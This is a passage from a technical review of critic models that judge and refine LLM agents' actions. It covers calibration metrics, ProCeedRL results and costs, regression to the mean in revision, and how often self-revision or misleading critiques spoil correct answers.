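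Training a critic specially for the job helps, though perhaps less than the headline results suggest. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic that located mistakes better than the much larger judges, even in a scientific field it had not trained on. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked critics to pick the better of two actions in 984 cases, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper's own trained 4-billion-parameter critic averaged 78.6%, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 75.1% and GPT-5 at 74.4%. But its lead came entirely from one of the four sets of tasks, where it scored 86.4% and the commercial models scored below 50%. The critic had trained on other examples from that set. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on the two sets new to the critic. Critics that scored below 50% on the benchmark often made agents perform worse when used to choose among eight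 candidates.

A critic with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the user's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with some types of fault. Those faults had not changed the reply, so the judge could not have detected them, and it flagged the original, correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs, although this was a simple setting. Newer models can raise false alarms too. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful coding runs. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 each reported a mistake in at most one, but the runs were presented to them differently.

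A critic may do better or worse than this during a run. The judges in the benchmarks by Fan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues read finished runs, so they could use later events as clues. A live critic can't see later events, but it doesn't always need to name the exact step, because the agent may still have time to recover if the critic objects one step late.

### Ranking and calibration

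To intervene at the right times, a critic has to rank steps well and put its scores on the right scale. The usual measure of ranking, or discrimination, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen good case higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Depending on the critic, a good case may be a correct step or a position from which the run succeeds.

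Calibration means that scores match frequencies: of all the positions that a critic scores at 0.7, about 70% should lead to success. A common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts scores into bins and averages the gap between score and success rate, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − success rate in bin b|

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), for example, uses ten bins and calculates success rates from repeated continuations. It also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the critic's score and the success rate and depends on both ranking and calibration.

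AUROC can't show whether a threshold is sensible, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that transforming the scores can change their calibration without changing their order. Suppose three positions have true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a critic reports their squares, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The critic ranks the positions perfectly, but if it intervenes whenever a score is below 0.3, it intervenes at two positions, when only one has a true value that low. Likewise, the AUROC of 0.94 for Vasudev and colleagues' critic doesn't show whether a particular threshold would suit it.

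A critic that always reports the average success rate has almost no calibration error, but it can't tell one step from another, so good calibration isn't enough either. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, the household simulation, where the success rate across all steps was 5.7%. Training on outcomes lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%, depending on the training method. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare.

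Poor calibration is often easy to repair if the ranking is good. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a critic that ranked single steps of mathematical solutions well (AUROC 0.972). Adjusting its scores with 100 labelled examples reduced the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. In a related test, an adjustment fitted on mathematics problems worked in other domains, but not for code. A critic for agents would probably need a new adjustment when the agent changes, because the value of a position depends on the agent.

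The threshold depends on how likely the agent is to succeed after an intervention. If redoing a step always led to a 60% chance of success, a calibrated value critic should intervene whenever its score is below 0.6. An uncalibrated critic could miss many of these cases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a reward model whose raw score was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. The chance of success after an intervention also varies from step to step, so no single threshold on value is right for every step. In the museum example, the critic could correctly give the ninth step a value of 0.02, but having the agent redo it might not improve the chance of success.

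## How is a poor action refined, and how much does it help?

Redoing a poor action is worthwhile only if the new action is better by enough to justify judging every step. The most direct evidence comes from ProCeedRL, which Gao and colleagues built to train agents. They also measured how much its critic helps an agent that has not been trained with ProCeedRL.

### One step in ProCeedRL

Each step of a run goes as follows:

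1. The agent reads its context and writes an action.
2. If the environment allows a reset, the software executes the action and collects the observation. If not, it goes straight to the critic.
3. The critic reads the history, the action and any observation, then returns a score from 0 to 10 and a written critique.
4. If the score is above 3, the action stands. If it is 3 or lower, the software rewinds the agent and the environment to just before the action, and a refining model writes a new one.
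5. The software executes the new action, adds it to the context with its observation, and the agent continues from there.

The refining model can be the agent's own model or another one. If hₜ is the history before the step, aₜ the old action, lₜ its score and kₜ the critique, the new action is

a′ₜ = μ(hₜ, aₜ, lₜ, kₜ)

where μ is the refining model. The discarded observation is not an input, so the refining model learns about it only through the critique.

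Suppose that in the museum example the vague first query scores 4 and is kept. The agent then searches for Tomas Reed's birthplace, and the critic scores this search 1 because the article describes Reed as the director. The refined query can ask for the founder instead, but the article about Reed stays in the context because ProCeedRL rewinds only the latest step. The critic also doesn't score the replacement, so a bad refinement goes into the run unchecked.

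The critic's prompt lets it suggest actions as well as judge them. On search tasks, the refining model receives the critic's proposed search terms along with the score and critique. In ALFWorld, the critic considers whether the action was logical, brought the goal closer or was a mistake, and can then name a better action from the list the game currently allows. The refining prompt for ALFWorld has no separate place for this suggestion, but the critique may well mention it. Some refined actions are probably the critic's own proposals, which matters when the critic is a stronger model than the agent.

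### Results without training

Gao and colleagues tested the procedure on Qwen3-8B with three critics: Qwen3-8B itself, a larger model from the same family, and a DeepSeek model. Each critic also wrote the replacement actions, so in two of the three setups these came from a larger model than the agent. Frames has 824 questions that require combining several sources, and the ALFWorld tasks are the 134 set in unfamiliar rooms.

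| Critic and refining model | Frames | WebWalkerQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.92% | 18.64% | 47.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.83% | 21.18% | 69.21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 37.54% | 21.32% | 64.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0528 | 41.18% | 21.03% | 64.55% |

When Qwen3-8B acted as its own critic, it answered about 57 more questions on Frames and completed about 30 more household tasks. On WebWalkerQA it answered only about 17 more of the 680 questions, a gain small enough that chance could explain much of it.

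The larger critics were not reliably better. DeepSeek did best on Frames, but both larger models did worse than Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld. That difference was six or seven tasks, so it is weak evidence that a self-critic is better there. The results do show that most of the benefit on these tasks doesn't depend on a stronger model.

### What a critic-guided run costs

The critic writes a judgement at every step, including the many steps that it leaves alone. Gao and colleagues estimate the cost of a critic-guided run, relative to an ordinary one, as

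1 + (average critic tokens per step) / (average agent tokens per step)

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.

| Agent and task | Agent tokens per step | Critic tokens per step | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 857 | 1,321 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 1,411 | 1,111 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, Frames | 1,010 | 761 | 1.75 |

On ALFWorld, one critic-guided run uses about as many tokens as 2.5 ordinary runs for the 8B model and 1.8 for the 1.7B model. Most of the critic's tokens are reasoning before its verdict. A critic that doesn't reason first writes only 212 tokens per step, which lowers the 8B model's ratio to 1.25, but the paper doesn't report an accuracy for this version.

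The formula has no separate term for redone actions. If the agent redoes a fifth of its steps and each new action is as long as the old one, the ratio rises from 2.54 to about 2.74. The formula also leaves out the text the critic reads, which grows during the run. It counts a DeepSeek token as equal to a Qwen3-8B token, although the larger model costs more to run. But the ratio is per step, so it also leaves out the tokens saved when a run succeeds early instead of failing at the 50-step limit.

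### The same computation spent on more runs

The compute used for a critic could instead be used to run the agent several times. If every household task had the same 47% chance of success, 2.5 independent ordinary runs would include at least one success about 80% of the time (1 − 0.53^2.5 ≈ 0.80), compared with 69% for one critic-guided run. But the real figure for repeated runs must be lower than 80%, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks again.

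Gao and colleagues measured the benefit of critic guidance on ALFWorld with pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k runs completes. They compared runs by estimated computation, counting two critic-guided runs of the 8B model as five ordinary ones. Critic-guided runs reached the same pass@k as ordinary runs with about half the computation. Additional ordinary runs eventually added almost nothing to pass@k, and the critic-guided agent exceeded the level where they stalled with two runs for the 8B model and eight for the 1.7B model. Adding 0.2 to the computation estimate for redone actions would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

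This is good evidence that the critic lets the agent complete tasks it would otherwise almost never complete. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful run. ALFWorld checks success automatically, but a person with five different answers to a search question still has to choose one. The search tasks also lack a comparison at equal resource use, and there the gains are smaller while a critic-guided run still uses about 1.75 times the resources of an ordinary one.

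### Seeing the result first

The critique is one of several things that the procedure adds. Another is information about the action's result, which the system gets before committing to the action if the critic scores it after execution. For example, an agent in ALFWorld might open a drawer and find it empty. If the critic objects, the software closes the drawer, and the critique given to the refining model can mention that the drawer was empty. The agent then knows that the object isn't there without having used a step.

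The step limit makes this advantage larger. ProCeedRL's algorithm counts a rewound step and its replacement as one step, so a search agent limited to 10 steps could make up to twice as many searches as an ordinary agent. Much of the work in ALFWorld, a household game, is looking in different places, which may partly explain why the gain there was so much larger than on the search tasks.

The ALFWorld critic also receives a description of the environment's configuration. If that description includes anything missing from the agent's prompt, the critic can give the agent new information as well as judge its actions, even when the critic and agent are the same model.

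Hiding the observation from the critic would be a useful control. The system already does this when the environment is irreversible, but Gao and colleagues report results only for environments that allow a reset. Their results may therefore be too optimistic for an agent that sends emails or makes payments.

### A second try

Redoing an action can help even if the critique is useless, because the critic's score still selects which actions to redo. An agent samples its actions partly at random, so if the score picks out the unusually bad ones, a new attempt will be better on average.

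ProCeedRL's experiments don't include a control that redoes the same low-scoring actions without showing the refining model the score or the critique. They also don't include an agent that reasons for longer at each step. The self-critic on ALFWorld writes more tokens than the agent does, so some of the gain could come from that extra reasoning.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared critique with plain regeneration for whole runs. Its agent and critic, both based on Qwen3-4B, trained together. For each task, the agent made one run and then eight more, either after reading critiques of the first run or with no critique. The gain was the average reward of the eight later runs minus the reward of the first. On WebShop, the simulated store, the gain was 5.4 to 7.5 points with critiques and 0.2 to 0.8 without, depending on the stage of training. On ScienceWorld, a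 text simulation of school science experiments, it was 2.8 to 3.8 points with critiques and 0.3 to 0.4 without.

The critiques changed what the agent did. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison of the runs, the agent fixed the problem named in the critique about 75% of the time early in training and at least 90% of the time later.

But the small gain from regeneration is weak evidence about the value of a second try. The same agent produces the first run and the eight fresh runs, so their averages should be about the same. A second try helps when the system retries only poor attempts or keeps the best one, and this comparison did neither. The critic also saw the finished run's official score and the scoring rules, which a critic in the middle of a run does not have. The experiment shows that a good critique can make the next attempt better than one made without a critique, but it does not show how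 much of ProCeedRL's gain comes from this effect.

### Specific and generic feedback

If the content of a critique matters, a specific message should help more than a vague one about the same error. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested this with tool calls in which the agent invents a detail the user never gave. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney without naming a date, and the agent makes one up.

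The critic is a small add-on to the agent's model. It reads the model's internal activity as the agent writes a tool call, then blocks the call before execution if it detects an invented detail. Two conditions used the same detector but sent the agent different messages. In one, the agent received only a message that the system had blocked the call because of a hallucination. In the other, the message named the invented parameter.

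After a block, the agent corrected itself in 37.0% of runs with the specific message and 23.9% with the generic one. On a second set of tasks, less like the critic's training data, the figures were 29.3% and 20.0%, but this difference is less certain because each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. With the generic message, the agent often guessed a new value for the same parameter or changed a different one. Agents that recovered made fewer failed attempts beforehand with the specific message than with the generic one (1.06 against 1.47 on the first set of tasks).

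The effect on whole tasks was smaller. The success rate was 16.4% without intervention, 20.3% with the generic message and 22.1% with the specific one, so blocking bad calls produced more of the improvement than explaining them did. However, the generic message reduced the share of required parameters that the agent supplied correctly from 54.8% to 41.9%, while the specific message left it nearly unchanged at 54.4%.

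The appended feedback here addresses a narrow kind of error with an obvious remedy, which is to ask the user. It is harder to say what is wrong with a search query, and the agent still has to think of a better query.

### Written critiques and numerical scores

Yang and colleagues compared written critiques with numerical scores in Critique-Guided Improvement, their system in which the agent refines five draft actions into one. The numerical scores come from DGAP, a model trained to rate how closely an action matches an expert's. The table gives the agent's average task scores, out of 100, across WebShop, ScienceWorld and the crafting game TextCraft. The agent is Llama-3-8B, either as released or after training on expert runs.

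| Critic | Agent as released | Agent trained on expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| Numerical score (DGAP) | 23.64 | 56.08 |
| The agent's own model | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| GPT-4o | 32.28 | 54.04 |
| Trained 8B critic | 61.44 | 62.21 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that written critiques are more effective than numerical signals, but in the table this depends on who writes the critiques. The numerical score beat the agent's own critiques for both agents, and it slightly beat GPT-4o's critiques for the agent trained on expert runs. The trained critic did best in both columns, but it was also trained differently from DGAP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of a score.

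Llama-3-8B's failure at self-critique contrasts with ProCeedRL, where Qwen3-8B improved substantially as its own critic. Llama-3-8B is older and weaker, and it doesn't reason at length before answering. It also had to judge actions without seeing their results, and it rewrote its action at every step instead of only after a low score. Any of these could explain the difference.

### Advice from a stronger model

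Much of the trained critic's large gain probably comes from knowledge of the tasks. GPT-4 wrote its training critiques by comparing the agent's actions with an expert's run, and Yang and colleagues kept only the critiques from runs that went on to succeed. An agent with this critic scored 61.44, while an agent trained on expert runs but given no critic scored 51.66. Training the first agent on expert runs as well added almost nothing, as we would expect if the critic mostly passes on what the expert runs contain.

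The paper describes 350 of the training simulations as coming from ScienceWorld's test set, and the evaluation used 200 test tasks from the same environment. If that description is accurate and the tasks overlap, the rise in the ScienceWorld score from 14.48 to 68.51 overstates how well the critic would do on new tasks.

The prompts in *From Uncertainty to Action*, by Li and colleagues, range from advising the agent to doing the task for it. One asks the agent to criticise its own reasoning before it acts. Another gives it a critique with a corrected step and tells it to run that step next. A third gives it code from a supervisor and tells it to execute the code without changes, so if the agent then succeeds, the credit for that step belongs to the supervisor.

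### Critics for software agents

Work on coding agents provides the best measurements of how much agents copy from their critics. These agents fix bugs or add features in existing software, in runs that can exceed a hundred steps. Their critics usually append feedback instead of rewinding the run.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that commented every 5 or 10 steps while an agent worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Claude Opus 4.6 first served as the critic for the much weaker Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B fixed 8.8% of the bugs alone, 26.8% with high-level advice that could not mention code changes or where to look, and 40.6% with detailed advice.

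The detailed advice worked largely because the agent copied it. In a sample of 50 tasks with feedback every five steps, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final code came directly from the critic in 23 tasks, compared with one task when the advice was high-level. Still, the high-level advice tripled the agent's success rate with almost no copying, so a strong critic can help without writing the solution. The high-level advice raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28.

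Gandhi and colleagues then trained small critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate Opus's high-level advice. The best critic raised the success rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These figures slightly overstate the gains because, for each combination of agent and critic, the paper reports the result from whichever feedback interval worked better.

Part of the gain came from getting agents to submit their work. After step 100 of 150, the critic's prompt included a reminder to recommend submission, since unsubmitted work earns no credit. The agent with the largest gain, GLM-4.7-Flash, submitted its work in 36.0% of runs without a critic and 83.4% with one. Its success rate rose from 21.6% to 37.6%, but the share of its submissions that were correct fell from 60% to 45%. An automatic reminder to submit, without a critic, might have produced some of the gain.

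For GPT-OSS-120B, however, the content of the critiques mattered. Without a critic, this agent submitted its work in 95.2% of runs and succeeded in 20.4%. An untrained 4B critic raised the submission rate to 100% but lowered the success rate to 16.8%. After training, the same critic raised the success rate to 34.8%.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) tested several critics with newer models. One was SWE-PRM, a 2025 system that reviews the agent's recent steps for twelve kinds of inefficiency and sends written guidance. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol was the critic and Qwen3.8-27B was the agent. SWE-PRM raised the success rate from 65.9% to 68.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and from 32.4% to 36.6% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 harder engineering tasks. The gain on Terminal-Bench is uncertain because results varied by about 3 points between repeated runs.

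Their own critic, Opera, did better, reaching 73.8% and 41.3%. It raises one problem at a time, in a note that gives the evidence, the smallest fix, and a test for whether the problem is gone. The note stays in the agent's context until the test passes. This catches cases where the agent follows the advice but the problem remains, such as when it adds a suggested check to the code and the program still fails.

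Before a note reaches the agent, Opera makes a separate call to the critic model to check whether the evidence supports the note. A similar check decides when to close it. When Mei and colleagues removed both checks, Opera's gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE. Much of the benefit therefore came from withholding or correcting the critic's mistakes, a safeguard that ProCeedRL lacks.

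Opera suggests that the critic doesn't have to be stronger than the agent if the agent is capable, since such an agent can get much of the benefit from reviewing its own work. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points with themselves as critic, at least as much as with a Claude model, although the runs with and without a critic weren't matched for computation. A weak agent seems to need outside knowledge and must still be able to use it. The weaker Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from its own critiques on the other two benchmarks but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's, and on DeepSWE it completed no tasks with any critic.

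Scoring actions without critiquing them has helped these agents less. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) trained a process reward model to choose among an agent's candidate actions. On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, the reward model reduced GPT-5 mini's steps per task from 15.2 to 12.2, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 57% to 51%. The cost per task rose from $0.029 to $0.053.

A difference of six tasks could be chance, and the problem is probably the scores more than the missing critique. The model learned from hand-written rules that reward behavior such as opening relevant files and avoiding repetition. Under those rules, successful runs averaged 0.489 and failed runs 0.482, so a high score barely predicted whether the agent would fix the bug.

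## Does revising a good action make it worse?

A critic that redoes many actions will sometimes redo good ones. Gao and colleagues warn that making a model reflect on a good action may confuse it and lead it to produce a worse one. Three of their results support leaving good actions alone, but they are weaker evidence that reflection confuses the model, because an agent that simply tried again after an unusually good action would also tend to do worse.

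### Three results from ProCeedRL

In one test, Gao and colleagues collected steps from Frames, WebWalkerQA and ALFWorld that the critic had scored below 5, generated a refined action for each, and had the same critic score it. Most low-scoring actions improved substantially, but the gains were smaller for actions with higher original scores.

Gao and colleagues also varied the intervention threshold. As they raised it, the critic redid more low-scoring steps and the agent's accuracy rose, but by less with each increase, and at high thresholds accuracy fell. They attribute the fall to refinements that replaced adequate actions with worse ones.

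The other result comes from training. Gao and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on example runs. They trained it further with ProCeedRL at the normal threshold, ProCeedRL with about twice as many rewinds, or ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from its own unaided runs.

| Training | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Frames | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
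| Starting model | 62.13% | 20.07% | 37.50% | 10.51% | 19.85% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.83% | 23.60% | 43.59% | 10.10% | 19.51% |
| ProCeedRL, normal threshold | 73.87% | 29.52% | 46.42% | 13.79% | 23.01% |
| ProCeedRL, about twice the rewinds | 65.87% | 19.11% | 40.13% | 10.10% | 20.16% |

The agent trained with extra rewinds did worse than the one trained with the normal threshold on all five sets of questions. On MuSiQue, it scored 10 points lower than that agent and slightly lower than the starting model. MuSiQue has about 2,500 test questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a 10-point gap. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the 8-point gap there amounts to ten questions.

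Worse actions are only one possible reason for this. Refined actions differ from what the agent would normally write, and Gao and colleagues note that mixing them directly with the agent's own actions harms reinforcement learning. They give refined actions less weight to limit the harm, but doubling the rewinds still adds more refined actions. The agent might therefore have learned less even if every refinement had improved the action.

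### Regression to the mean

The re-scoring test covered only actions that scored below 5, so it provides little evidence about good actions. The critic also judged changes that it had asked for, so it may well approve of a query that uses its suggested search terms even if the results are no better.

Good actions can also score lower after revision because of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by one closer to average. Suppose redone actions score 6 on average, whatever the original scored. An action that scored 2 then gains four points on average, and one that scored 9 loses three. The gain shrinks as the original score rises and eventually becomes a loss, even though reflection hasn't confused the agent.

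Errors in the critic's scores have the same effect. A critic might score the same query 3 on some readings and 7 on others. The query enters a sample of low-scoring actions only when it happens to score a 3, so its next score will tend to be higher even if the query doesn't change.

Regression to the mean can also explain why accuracy rises and then falls as the threshold goes up. Suppose an agent's actions score 3, 6 and 9 equally often, and a redone action again scores 6 on average. The average is 6 with no critic, 7 if only the 3s are redone, and 6 again if everything is redone, so it never falls below 6. If an agent's accuracy did fall below its level without a critic, that would suggest that refined actions were worse than fresh ones. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this comparison.

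To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare refined actions with fresh ones written at the same step. Let s be the original action's score, F the average score of fresh actions, and R the average score of refined actions. The change after refinement is

R − s = (F − s) + (R − F)

F − s is regression to the mean, and R − F is the effect of showing the model its earlier action and the critique. Suppose an action scored s = 9 and fresh actions at that step average F = 7. If refined actions also average R = 7, the new action scores two points lower on average, entirely because of regression to the mean. If they average R = 5, showing the model its earlier action and the critique lowers the score by another two points.

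The experiment would have to include actions with high scores. The model that writes the fresh actions must not see the original action, its score or the critique. Scoring some unchanged actions twice would show how much the critic's scores vary for the same action. The comparison should also use a measure other than the critic's score, such as how often the agent succeeds when it continues from each action.

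Under either explanation, a critic should usually leave good actions alone. The explanation still matters for choosing a remedy, because a better refining prompt might prevent confusion but can't make an unusually good action easier to match.

### Revising and answering again

The closest tests use single answers rather than actions in a run, so they are only indirect evidence. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models that revised an earlier answer with models that answered the same question again. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the two methods gave statistically indistinguishable results for four of five models. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly worse when it revised.

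Reflection itself did do harm on another task. The models read film reviews and guessed the reviewers' ratings from 1 to 10, and all five were significantly less accurate when they revised their answers than when they answered again. Tao and colleagues suggest that revision pulls answers toward the ratings a model usually gives, although they don't rule out other explanations. Most of these models are old, but the paper reports the same general pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

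Models in this study revised without new information. A critic that has read the search results can add new information, so revising with its feedback may work better than a fresh attempt, as it did in the whole-run comparison by Li and colleagues. But that comparison started from ordinary runs, not unusually good ones, so it doesn't show how revision affects good work.

### How often revision loses a correct answer

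An average can hide the answers that revision spoils, because the answers it repairs offset them. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measures the two separately for 29 open-weight models that received no outside feedback. The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.

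Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Drops were most common on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models. On the other two tasks, school mathematics and causal inference, accuracy fell in about a third of cases.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report better results. Revision usually helped the five models they tested on logic puzzles, reasoning and expert questions, and word games. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems (SAT), where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and answers are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35.0% or slightly less to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

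Revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of SAT questions, but on up to 13.25% of questions in BBEH and HLE, two harder tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. These percentages understate the risk to a correct answer because they are shares of all questions, including those the model first got wrong. The 13.25% comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH's multiple-choice questions. The model initially got only 35% of these right, so revision changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

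A high harm rate can reflect regression to the mean rather than confusion. On HLE, Haiku initially answered 11% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and lost 77% of those answers when it revised. Its overall accuracy still rose to 13.5%, so if its second answers had been unrelated to its first, it would have lost about 86.5% of its correct answers. Many of its correct first answers were probably lucky guesses that it didn't repeat.

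### The base-rate effect

Revision becomes riskier as initial accuracy rises, because there are more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. If p is the initial accuracy, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − ph

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% right. With a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%, revision fixes 40 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 correct ones. Accuracy falls to 89.5%, even though revision is eight times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. The same rates give very different results when the starting accuracy is different.

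| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 25 | 67.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 96% | 16 | 48 | 92.8% |

Zhang reports a real case near 90%, in which Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% of the BoolQ questions correctly. Its recovery rate was 35.0% and its harm rate 5.4%, so revision corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate and a much higher harm rate of 19.1%, but it gained 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4%. That starting score is very low for this model on such problems, so some of the gain may come from a second chance to finish an answer or format it correctly.

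Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the names correction rate and corruption rate for the same two quantities and calculates when they balance. Revision improves accuracy only if

r > h × p/(1 − p)

For revision to raise accuracy, the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) must be more than 3 times the harm rate (the share of correct answers it makes wrong) when initial accuracy is 75%, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1 in 19 lowers accuracy even if revision corrects every wrong answer.

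This arithmetic helps to explain why revision reduced accuracy in an early study. Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to revise its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. As Reitich points out, only nine answers were wrong to begin with, while GPT-4 must have replaced at least eight correct answers with wrong ones. When the software used the known solutions to prevent changes to correct answers, the total rose to 195.

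Revision doesn't always lower accuracy when it starts high. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100% on SAT because it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. Still, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that gains were generally larger on difficult tasks. Averaged over several correction methods and models, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but only from 80.0% to 80.2% on commonsense questions.

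In the formula for single actions, p is the share of actions that are already good. The formula also applies to whole runs if the disruption rate replaces the harm rate. A critic can improve the balance by choosing well which actions to redo.

### False alarms

A critic that usually recognises good actions can still revise more good actions than poor ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are good and 100 are poor. If the critic flags 80% of the poor actions and 10% of the good ones, it revises 80 poor actions and 90 good ones. If revision fixes half of those poor actions and spoils half of those good ones, the agent ends up with five fewer good actions.

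False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how MagicSchool, an education company, checks its AI product with language-model judges. The company found that a false-alarm rate of just 1% could produce more false alarms than real failures and overwhelm reviewers. If one output in 1,000 is bad, that rate produces about ten false alarms for each real failure. Current agents make mistakes more often than that, but a critic that suits a weak agent may raise too many false alarms for a better one.

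Asking a critic for suggestions may make false alarms more common. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs and asked whether each met its requirements. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more errors when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and fix the code. ProCeedRL's critic also gives explanations and suggestions, but it can often see what an action achieved.

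Other critics are too lenient, like the two models that Fan and colleagues examined. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of written solutions and found that 60–65% of the errors made by the best three were wrong answers they accepted. One of the three was Qwen3-8B, ProCeedRL's self-critic. False alarms may be fairly rare with a lenient critic and a low threshold, but raising the threshold makes the critic redo more good actions, even if it ranks actions well.

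### Pressure to change something

Once a critic has flagged an action, the refining model may change it even if the criticism is wrong. ProCeedRL's prompt for search tasks tells the model to redo its query to improve it, and doesn't give it the option to keep the original.

The wording of such prompts affects how much harm revision does. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Some encouraged the model to keep its answer, and others to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. Stronger encouragement to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but least with a neutral one that asked for a quick check and allowed changes only when the passage clearly contradicted the answer.

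When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to review its clues in the word game Codenames, it replaced the clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved at the game, so this isn't a general result. But it suggests that a very high revision rate is an easy warning sign, because a model that changes nearly every action it reviews probably isn't checking which ones need to change.

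Revision can be useless when the system strongly favors keeping the original. In one of Zhang's mathematics tests, the software kept the original answer unless OLMo-3-7B's output clearly called for a change. The same 533 of 1,319 answers were right before and after revision.

### Misleading critiques

A critique can also wrongly fault a good action and lead the agent to abandon it. Reitich measured how extra material affects the revision of working code. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, 28 stopped working. When it also received material written by a second model, Mistral, 100 stopped working. The original programs and the instruction to revise were the same in both cases, so the added material caused the additional failures. Because all the programs worked at the start, this test didn't measure whether the material would help repair broken ones.

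Another model's input can help if that model is better at the task. In a separate test on 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when given Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when given Llama's. A critic that is weaker than the agent at a particular kind of step could similarly make the agent's actions worse.

Models may also struggle to tell good advice from bad. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers and asked them to reconsider their own answers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Peers who all gave the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

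These figures probably exaggerate how badly a wrong critique would affect an agent. Six peers create more pressure than a single critic, and the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which limits how much good advice could help. The effect also varied widely between models. When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, up from 4.1%, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4%, up from 10.5%.

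Telling the models to think step by step reduced the harm from wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5% in that comparison, but also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect once more had the same drawback. Qu and colleagues conclude that models need to check advice against evidence from the task.

### Keeping the better version

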